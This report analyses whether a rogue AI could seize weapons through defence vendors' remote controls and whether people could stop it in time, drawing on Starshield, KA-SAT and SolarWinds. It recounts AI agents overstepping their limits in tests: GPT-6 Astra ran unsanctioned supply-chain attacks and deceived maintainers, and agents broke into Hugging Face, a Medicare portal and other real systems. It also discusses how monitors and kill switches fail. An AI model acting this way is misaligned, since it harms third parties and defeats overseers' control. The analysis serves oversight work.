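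| Starshield, October 2026 | Disputed between Musk and the White House | Connection above about 160 km/h | Overnight | Lost drones and failed interceptions | Slower flight and other networks | Ten days |
| Starshield, from November 2026 | Unknown; SpaceX denies any change | Connection above 161 km/h | Overnight or within days | More drones lost and missions cancelled | Slower flight and other networks | Only over Ukrainian-held land by early December |
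| Iran's F-14s, from 1979 | US government | Parts and support | Over years | Fewer flyable jets | Stripped, smuggled and home-made parts | Never restored; some jets flew for decades |

None of these cutoffs paralysed a whole army. The Kherson blackout came closest, though only in one area, because it disrupted communications, surveillance and artillery together. Elsewhere, soldiers lost the functions that depended on the supplier and kept fighting with what they had left. The speed of a cutoff made surprisingly little difference. SpaceX could disconnect terminals in a night, but this would not necessarily defeat the people using them.

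This counts against both the fear that an AI could switch off an army and the hope that people could switch off an AI's weapons. An AI that captured one vendor should expect to slow an army and blind parts of it. People who kept the same controls should expect a similar effect on the AI's forces, unless its weapons depended unusually heavily on that vendor. The earlier table got its dramatic results by multiplying the number of weapons by the share a vendor can stop, which looks too simple because crews can fly more slowly or switch to a cable.

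A limited effect might still be enough for an AI that needed only a few hours to copy itself elsewhere, or for soldiers trying to reach its servers. The failure at Beryslav did Ukraine little lasting harm because its army could return and try again, but soldiers closing in on an AI might get only one attempt.

### Why a larger cutoff could be worse

All of the Ukrainian cases were partial, applying only to a chosen area, speed, group of users or kind of information. Musk claimed on 24 October that the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately" if Starlink were turned off. He has an interest in making his company appear indispensable, and nobody has tested the claim. Russia's front didn't collapse when it lost its terminals, although Russia had been using the network without permission and may have relied on it less. A complete shutdown in Ukraine would affect tens of thousands of terminals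 that carry everyday military communications, so the Starshield limit is a poor guide to how bad it would be.

If several vendors cut off an army at once, they could also do far more damage than the separate cases suggest, because armies survive the loss of one supplier by turning to another. Suppose an army flies 100 drone missions a day over its main satellite network. If it lost that network, it could still fly 40 over mobile phone networks and 20 over a second satellite service. The table shows how many missions a day the army would lose in each cutoff.

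| What the army loses | Missions it can still fly | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main satellite network | 60 | 40 |
| Mobile phone networks | 100 | 0 |
| Second satellite service | 100 | 0 |
| All three at once | 0 | 100 |

The army would lose all 100 missions if the three cutoffs came together, but someone who studied them separately would count only 40 lost in total and conclude that the army was fairly safe. The Ukrainian evidence resembles the first row, since crews who lost fast Starshield service could still try phones, relays and HiSKY. An AI that captured many vendors could also take away those substitutes, as could people acting against an AI.

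An AI could also time a cutoff to do more damage, disabling an army when its own force, or another country's, was ready to move. The Kherson outage seems to have surprised everyone near the front, and Mint's account gives no sign that Russian commanders had prepared an attack to coincide with it. An AI could also switch the service on and off, making it hard for crews to plan. Loza complained about this kind of uncertainty, with drones that seemed fine until they suddenly lost their connection.

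People did almost all the adapting, which is another reason for caution. They laid cables, reconfigured drones, smuggled aircraft parts and learned how slowly they had to fly. An AI that seized weapons over a network and had few human helpers would find many of these workarounds difficult, so the same cutoff could hurt its force more than it hurt Ukraine or Russia. An army that replaced most of its soldiers with machines would also lose some of this ability to adapt.

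But more automation doesn't always make a force easier to cut off. The Starshield limit hurt because pilots needed a constant connection to steer. A drone that could navigate and choose targets by itself might fly on at full speed after losing its satellite link. A vendor could then stop it only if the drone still needed authorization or would accept a stop signal through another channel. This would make it harder for an AI to disable such drones through a communications company, but also harder for people to disable them if the AI already controlled them.

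## Whether an intruder or an AI could capture a vendor's controls

The people behind those cutoffs either ran the controls or could influence someone who did. To use the same controls, an AI would usually have to take them from their rightful holders. No AI is known to have done this to a weapons vendor, but human intruders have taken over suppliers' systems several times, and in 2026 AI models broke into real organisations during tests that went wrong.

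### The KA-SAT attack

The closest precedent involves KA-SAT, a satellite that supplies broadband to homes and businesses across Europe, and dates from the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in early 2022. The Ukrainian army and police also used the satellite at the time. The American company Viasat had bought it from the French operator Eutelsat, but a Eutelsat subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran the ground network.

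At 03:02 UTC on 24 February, malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine began to crowd other users off the KA-SAT network, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Staff at both companies were still struggling to remove those modems when, from about 04:15, large numbers of others across much of Europe left the network over some 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. Intruders had got into the operator's modem management system and ordered many modems at once to overwrite data they needed to get online. Tens of thousands of modems failed, including most of those active in Ukraine.

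The intruders sent a command that the operator's own staff could have sent, and the modems executed it, so there was no need to break into each modem separately. Viasat had an interest in how the attack was described, but other investigators support the main point of its account. Aerospace America compared that account with a study from Johns Hopkins University and with the work of Ruben Santamarta, a Spanish researcher who examined one of the modems. In all three accounts, the attacker came in through the system for remote access to the company's network. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre.

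It is much less clear how badly the attack hurt Ukrainian forces. Victor Zhora, a senior official at Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, said in March 2022 that it had caused "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Many people took this to mean that the army had lost contact with its units, but that September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that they had misunderstood him. The army relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup, so the loss would have been huge only if the landlines had failed too. His later version seems more likely, since Ukrainian commanders kept directing their forces that day. It also fits the later cutoffs in Ukraine, when soldiers kept fighting with whatever links they had left. The first Starlink terminals arrived four days after the attack, so Ukraine partly solved its problem with one satellite vendor by depending on another.

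The attack also disrupted services far from the war. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity. Thousands of households in France lost their internet connection.

An intruder who changes the equipment itself can cause trouble that lasts for weeks after the vendor has removed the intruder. Viasat says it largely stabilised its network within hours and fully within several days, but the modems took far longer. Some recovered after an update sent over the satellite link, but many customers needed new ones. By 30 March, nearly five weeks after the attack, Viasat had shipped almost 30,000 replacements and was still sending more. The old modems had no physical damage, and a factory reset would have restored them, but replacing them was often quicker. When SpaceX lifted its limits on Starshield, by contrast, drones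 could use the service again almost immediately.

The intruders disrupted only one consumer service on one satellite. Viasat's other networks kept working, as did service to the government customers it managed directly on KA-SAT, and the company found no sign of tampering with the satellite or with its normal process for sending updates. Dividing the network into separate parts evidently limited the damage. However, another company was running the failed part for Viasat, so an army that had carefully inspected Viasat alone might have missed the weakness.

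Viasat's experience did not prevent a second break-in. Via Satellite's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the company confirmed "unauthorized access" in 2025, after Bloomberg named it among the victims of Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. Viasat said it had found no effect on customers, so the break-in is evidence that intruders can still get into such a company, but not that they can reach its controls.

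### Updates that customers trusted

Other intruders have captured the update channel itself. From March 2020 the American company SolarWinds unknowingly sent out updates to Orion, its network-monitoring software, in which Russian intelligence had hidden a way into customers' systems. Up to 18,000 customers installed one of these updates. The security company FireEye exposed the operation only in December, after finding intruders in its own network.

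The intruders were spying, and they chose their targets selectively. The White House later said they had exploited their access at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the customers who had installed a tampered update. An intruder who captures an update channel can evidently reach a huge number of customers and then take time to choose which to attack. Against an army, an intruder could quietly compromise thousands of weapons but exploit only a few before a war began.

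In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, the intruders destroyed data and had much less control over where the damage went. Russian military intelligence used updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to plant software that wiped computers. The software then spread by itself from Ukrainian offices to the networks of companies around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, was also hit. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. An AI that released similar software would risk wrecking computers it needed, so it would probably prefer a control that affected only the weapons it chose.

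### Two accidents

Attackers usually try to limit who notices them, so it is hard to tell from their attacks how far a vendor's mistake or malice could reach. Accidents are a better guide because nobody is limiting them to avoid notice. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix most of the machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks spent days recovering.

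Starlink, which armies use in combat, went down on 24 July 2025 when some of SpaceX's internal software failed. Customers around the world lost their connections for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink was down along the entire front. Crews flew some combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. The front held, but a few hours at night is too short to test Musk's claim that it would collapse without his network. The outage did show that a single fault inside SpaceX can cut off the whole Ukrainian army at once, which none of the deliberate limits did.

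| Event | Reach | Time before anyone noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | About ten weeks after the first tampered update, when computers failed | Ten days for Maersk |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | About nine months after the first tampered update | Months to remove the intruders |
| KA-SAT, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | About an hour or two, as modems disappeared | Days for the network; more than a month for the modems |
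| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Almost at once | Hours to days for most machines |
| Starlink, 2025 | Customers worldwide | At once | About two and a half hours |

Starlink customers all got their service back at about the same time because the fault had left their terminals unchanged. After KA-SAT and CrowdStrike, someone had to repair or replace the devices. The difference in recovery time would probably be greater for weapons, since a unit under fire can't wait for a technician or send its drones back to the factory. An AI could delay an army for a few hours by interrupting a service, but it would have to alter the weapons to keep the army weak for weeks.

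However, the accidents show only how widely a vendor's controls can affect its systems. CrowdStrike's engineers were already authorized to send updates and SpaceX's software already ran the network, but an intruder would first have to gain that access.

### Would an AI attack a supplier unasked?

Some AI models have tried to attack suppliers without being asked. The most systematic evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a series of cybersecurity puzzles before the model's release in September 2026. The instructions listed the computers it was allowed to attack. The records of earlier attempts described repeated failures, and the model seemed to have internet access.

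In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used a second AI model to simulate everything Astra encountered, including computers, websites and people. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that would normally block much of the behaviour being tested.

In some runs, Astra found signs that its target used open-source software, which anyone may inspect and propose changes to. It then tried to get harmful code into that software, which lay outside the limits of the exercise. It invented identities, offered harmless improvements to win trust, and misled the software's maintainers about what its changes did. Astra reached the final stage of such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to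 Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These percentages count runs in which a model tried to deliver its harmful code, even if the maintainer refused it, so 29.2 percent is not a success rate. An AI played the maintainers, so the test doesn't measure how often Astra would have fooled real people. But many runs ended early because the model was still struggling to open an account, so Souly and colleagues think longer runs would have produced more attacks.

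One extra sentence in the instructions made a big difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, Souly and colleagues added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 runs in 50 to 4 in 49. That is encouraging for a vendor that writes its instructions carefully, but 8 percent would still be far too high for an agent that could send updates to weapons. (An ordinary task would probably produce a much lower rate, because the ten scenarios were the worst of the hundred.)

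Astra also asked for permission in 82 percent of runs in those ten scenarios. Nobody was there to answer, and it always received an automatic reply telling it to go ahead using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. A vendor that let software approve its agents' routine requests might create the same problem.

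The biggest doubt about the test is whether Astra believed the simulation was real. It often spotted errors in the simulation and sometimes gave them as a reason to attack, so it might behave better when it thought the consequences were real. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it claimed to find errors that weren't there. In one case it miscounted a 64-character string as having 63 characters and concluded that the string was fake. Souly and colleagues therefore suspect that some of this reasoning was an excuse for the attack rather than its cause.

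A real maintainer had already faced a similar attack in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models, which the institute had deliberately given internet access. In ten of those runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

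This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding. A weapons vendor that builds open-source code into its products, as most software companies do, depends on strangers for the same kind of vigilance. However, code would have to pass through many steps to get from a volunteer's project into a weapon, and no agent in these tests was trying to reach one.

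### Breaches that nobody noticed

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

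The most serious breach gave Claude access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that anyone could download. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials collected there to get further into the company's infrastructure. This was a small supply-chain attack, though the victims had downloaded an unknown package, whereas SolarWinds's customers installed an update from a supplier they trusted.

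Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, the day after it began looking, and the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything. So a break-in by an AI may go undetected for about three months, even when its developer has a full transcript of what it did. A rogue AI running on computers that nobody was recording would leave no transcript to review.

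These breaches are fairly weak evidence that an AI could capture a defence vendor. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, that a competent arms maker should be able to stop. The breaches also occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, although a large company that relied on AI agents could easily run them that many times.

The three incidents are even weaker evidence about motives. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying to win the exercise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. But an agent with a hard task could still disable the army's weapons if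 it decided that using a vendor's controls was the best way to complete the task.

### How strong a defence can an AI defeat?

By December 2026, the best models could get through much stronger defences, at least in a simulation. AISI built a network called Zero Energy to resemble that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had separate areas for office work, management and research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Nobody had deliberately left a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

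According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. As recently as April, AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

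The price may matter as much as the success, because at $168 an attempt, an AI could try a thousand suppliers for $168,000. A vendor can no longer count on being too obscure to attack. An army's other vendors would be cheap to attack too, which is one more reason to doubt that five vendors would fail independently.

Zero Energy ran automatic protection software but had no security staff to respond to alarms, which made it easier to attack than a real defence company. Some protections were also off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI notes that Zero Energy was unusual in keeping everything on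 its own premises. Closed networks in the defence industry may well resemble it more than an ordinary office network does.

OpenAI's own tests had similar results. Astra could discover several flaws in a hardened operating system and combine them to take full control of a computer, and OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in its safety framework. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model against real products with no planted weaknesses, also measured a sharp improvement but found that Astra solved none of the hardest challenges.

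### From a break-in to a captured vendor

An AI that controlled a vendor's office computers would still have to do three things to control the vendor's weapons: reach the system that sends them orders or updates, get the weapons to accept a hostile order or update, and keep the vendor from undoing it.

A vendor can make the first of these hard by keeping the important system on a network with no connection to the internet. Such isolation has failed before. In 2008, malicious software on a flash drive got into the Pentagon's classified networks, and removing it took about 14 months. But isolation forces an AI to depend on a person to carry in its code, knowingly or not, and makes it hard for the AI to see what happens next. It can protect aircraft data that technicians load from a closed system, but it can't protect a satellite service nearly as well, because SpaceX has to be able to reach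 its terminals all the time. A vendor's fastest control is therefore likely to be the most exposed to an intruder.

Weapons can also check an update's digital signature, which shows that the update came from the vendor and that nobody changed it afterwards. This is a good defence against an impostor, but it is much less useful against an intruder who is already inside the vendor's systems. The tampered updates that SolarWinds's customers received carried the company's genuine signature. KA-SAT's intruders didn't need to forge an update, because they could use ordinary management commands. Signatures would seriously hinder an AI only if the vendor kept the means of signing out of the AI's reach and somebody inspected each update before signing it.

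Staged release means sending an update to a small group first and watching for problems before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike promised to do this after it sent a faulty update to everybody at once, and a staged release would have caught that mistake. It gives less protection against a deliberate attack. Suppose a vendor supplies 10,000 drones and sends each update to 100 of them two days before the rest. A hostile update that disabled drones immediately would disable only those 100. But an attacker could write the update to do nothing for a month, and all 10,000 drones would then have it before anyone saw the problem. An army at war might also insist on skipping the trial, for instance if its jammers needed new data before the next day's flights.

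Time also works against an intruder, and how much depends on what the intruder wants. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance of discovering an AI on any given day. It then has a 95 percent chance of lasting one day, but its chance of lasting 30 days is only

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or 21 percent. An AI that just wanted to disable an army might need very little time at the controls. KA-SAT's intruders did most of their damage in 45 minutes. An AI that wanted to steer the weapons would probably have to spend weeks inside learning how they worked. And if its captured weapons needed a live service or regular renewals, it would have to hold on to the vendor for as long as it used them, with the whole company now trying to get it out.

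The SolarWinds breach is a reason not to rely too much on this calculation. The intruders lasted nine months, so their chance of discovery must have been far below 5 percent a day. The calculation also assumes that the AI is an intruder. If the AI already worked for the vendor, its presence on the network wouldn't alarm anyone, and the defenders would have to notice that it was misusing access they had given it.

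A brief capture that disabled many weapons looks plausible, because human attackers did something similar to the KA-SAT satellite network and the best AI models can now carry out many of the steps. Lasting control of a defence vendor is much more speculative. The KA-SAT attack also gives reason not to treat commercial networks and defence vendors as equivalent targets, since most of the affected modems belonged to households and the government users that Viasat managed directly were unaffected.

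### What auditors find in the weapons

If the vendor's defences failed, the army would depend on the weapon's own defences. The best-known assessment of these is a 2018 GAO report, which said that the Pentagon's testers routinely found cyber vulnerabilities that could endanger a weapon's mission (Security Today, *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports*, 2018). In one test, GAO said, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Programme officials believed their weapons were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

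Those findings concerned weapons under development, and engineers may have fixed many of the flaws since. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon's largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, so some of the designs that worried auditors in 2018 may only now be reaching units. Meanwhile, the hardest AISI test that an AI had solved involved a weakly defended network in April and a hardened one by December of the same year.

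In 2025 Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons. GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can examine weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining staff have more programmes to oversee, or programmes outside their expertise, and troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. If auditors report fewer cyber flaws in the next few years, the reason may be that fewer people were looking for them.

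These audits also provide more evidence about weapons than about their vendors. In the KA-SAT attack, a thorough test of the modem might have found nothing wrong, because the modem followed commands from its operator's network. An army would need to test the vendor's management network and the contractors who run parts of it, and in many cases it probably has no right to do so.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with newly found vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor properly. An army would struggle to do either, because it can't send an update within hours to a drone that has no connection, and it can hardly withdraw a whole fleet of older aircraft in the middle of a war. To follow the first recommendation, it would need a fast update channel to every weapon, which is also what an intruder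 at the vendor would most want.

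## Whether people would act in time and the weapons would obey

Even if people still controlled a vendor, they would have to realise that an AI had taken over some weapons, agree to disable them, and give the order before the weapons had done most of their damage. The weapons would then have to stop. Deciding to cut off access can take much longer than doing it. Russian forces had been using Starlink without permission for some time before Ukraine and SpaceX blocked their terminals, but the block itself took only hours.

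### RAND's exercise

RAND's game "Robot Insurgency" is the closest thing to a rehearsal of this decision. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In each two-hour run, they heard briefings, questioned an expert, discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared, and recommended what the president should do. The game was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that had otherwise changed little.

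Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, but only one of the 12 people in the third had.

In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they received confirmation that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

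The players' choices in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have been hard to correct.

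The players also worried that more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

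The players wanted something like an off-switch, but they doubted that the government could use one. In every run they asked whether a wide shutdown was feasible. They did not know which machines were in use across the country or which were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of which were foreign. Some players thought a switch would work on a compromised machine only if it was physically built in. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too. A vendor might then never receive an order, or might be unable to tell whether it was genuine.

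Weapons make the choice harder than it would be for delivery robots. Grounding an army's drones might be the right response to a rogue AI, but it would be a terrible response to a Chinese attack. Suppose that grounding them prevents an amount of harm B if an AI has taken them over and causes an amount of harm C if it hasn't. Officials who put the chance of a takeover at p should ground the drones only if

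p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C).

If grounding the whole fleet in front of a hostile army could do four times as much harm as it might prevent, officials would have to be more than 80 percent sure before doing it. With several plausible suspects, they could easily stay below that for days. If they could ground only the squadron that was misbehaving, and this risked a quarter as much harm as it might prevent, they could act when they were just over 20 percent sure. A more selective switch therefore lets people act sooner, on weaker evidence.

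RAND's exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how fast they would decide. RAND describes what the players discussed but does not report how many favoured each option or how long they took to decide. The players also learned the attacker's identity after a week, and a real investigation might not identify the attacker that quickly. Seven weeks after the first Starshield limit, nobody had publicly established who was restricting Ukraine's drones, even though all the suspects were people who could be questioned.

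### Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

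On 4 July the agents' heavy use of an internal service crashed it. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how much the agents were communicating or why that mattered, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

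Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators looked again at their own agents only after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July they found evidence that those agents were probably responsible. That was nine days after the intrusion began and 23 days after on-call staff had let the June run continue.

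Once OpenAI had recognised the problem, it quickly stopped the evaluations the agents had been working on and told Hugging Face on 20 July. Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but they later found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models and ran the evaluations itself, yet it needed nine days to stop all of them. A government trying to disable every weapon an AI had captured would probably know less about where they were.

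The victim, Hugging Face, ended the attack two days after detecting it, before OpenAI had confirmed whose agents were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Soldiers who had a way to cut off their drones could likewise do so if the drones started attacking them, without knowing why.

### The Medicare portal

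The second incident went unnoticed for even longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines couldn't get some of the data it was looking for from one Australian agency. On 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public.

OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing old training activity, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.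 He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The government then added its own delays, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs from emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. A weekend followed, and on 15 September staff confirmed that the flaw was real, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

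| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI realised that its agents were involved | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The victim ended the attack or took the system offline | About 13 July | 15 September |
| Time from the start of the break-in until OpenAI realised | 9 days | 54 days |

Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before anyone detected the breach, but people then added about five more weeks. OpenAI knew about the breach for about 30 days before telling anyone in the government, and the portal stayed online for more than five days after that. Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter to discuss with technical staff at the other end, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Engineers at a weapons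 vendor might make the same mistake by treating a few strange commands to an army's drones as a software fault and emailing the army's technical contact, without telling the officers who could order a shutdown.

OpenAI has since become faster. It now monitors models in real time during training, and KBC reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require companies to report such incidents immediately. Infobae notes that the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and didn't define what counts as an out-of-control model.

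### What would differ in a war

Soldiers would probably notice an attack sooner than these two incidents suggest. The Medicare breach did no visible damage, so nobody in Australia had a reason to look for it. If drones fired on their own side, the army would notice within minutes, and a headquarters at war has officers on duty all night. They would know something was wrong, though they might not know whether the cause was an AI, an enemy hacker or a bad update.

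A military emergency would be harder to handle in other ways. OpenAI could study records of what its agents had done and stop them on its own authority, with no enemy attacking it. An AI that had captured weapons would have good reason to hide its role or frame a foreign state for the attack. It might also misdirect the weapons so slightly that crews blamed jamming or bad luck. A vendor that noticed a takeover would still need the government's permission to ground the army's weapons, or would have to risk breaking its contract and disarming its customer during a battle.

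OpenAI's new rule for alarms might help with the hesitation, though an army would give up far more by following it than a company does. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a serious boundary, responders have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement about an attack it has already studied, so the monitoring may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

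For OpenAI, a false alarm means some lost research time. Suppose an army's monitoring system raises one false alarm a month, and an AI takes over some drones once in ten years. Then only one alarm in 121 is real. An army that followed OpenAI's rule might have to ground drones unnecessarily up to 120 times in those ten years, and an enemy who learned how to trigger the alarm could ground them at will. Commanders would probably insist on more proof, which would bring back the delay the rule was supposed to remove.

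### Tools for stopping an AI

Even if people decided in time to stop a rogue AI, they would still need a working way to shut it off. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveyed the tools companies were building and found no single button that could shut off an AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many at once. Developers are therefore combining several partial defences, and OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

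Anthropic has concentrated on detecting sabotage. It tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only in some trials. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities new to the company, which has fixed some of them. Detection this unreliable would be a poor basis for a rule that grounds an army's drones, but it could at least prompt people to look more closely.

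MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Its operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only for credentials the product controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details that strangers had accidentally exposed online, and OpenAI had no power to cancel those logins.

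The most ambitious tool Axios describes is still a proposal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security suggested building AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. This resembles the hypothetical drone's expiring permission, except that it would stop the computers that run an AI instead of a weapon. Versions of the technology exist, but the centre thinks they would need much better protection against tampering, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip.

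All of these tools stop an AI or the computers it uses. They would disable a captured weapon only if the weapon needed the AI's continuous guidance. A drone that already had its instructions and could find its own target would continue its attack after the data centre shut down, so people would need a separate way to stop it.

### Weapons beyond the vendor's reach

A vendor can't stop a weapon that no longer depends on it. Some weapons finish their missions without any link, some sit on isolated networks, and some run software that their owners have changed. The table sets out what a vendor could still do in each case. Its entries are inferences from how vendors' controls work, and real weapons would often combine these features.

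| What the vendor tries | Weapon that needs no link in flight | Weapon on an isolated network | Weapon with replaced software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a live service | No effect on the current mission | No effect if the army runs its own links | Works if the weapon still uses the service |
| Sending a stop signal | Fails until the weapon reconnects | Fails unless somebody carries the signal in | Fails if the new software ignores it |
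| Refusing a renewal | Stops later missions, after the permission expires | Stops the weapon if its renewals come from the vendor | Fails if the new software skips the check |
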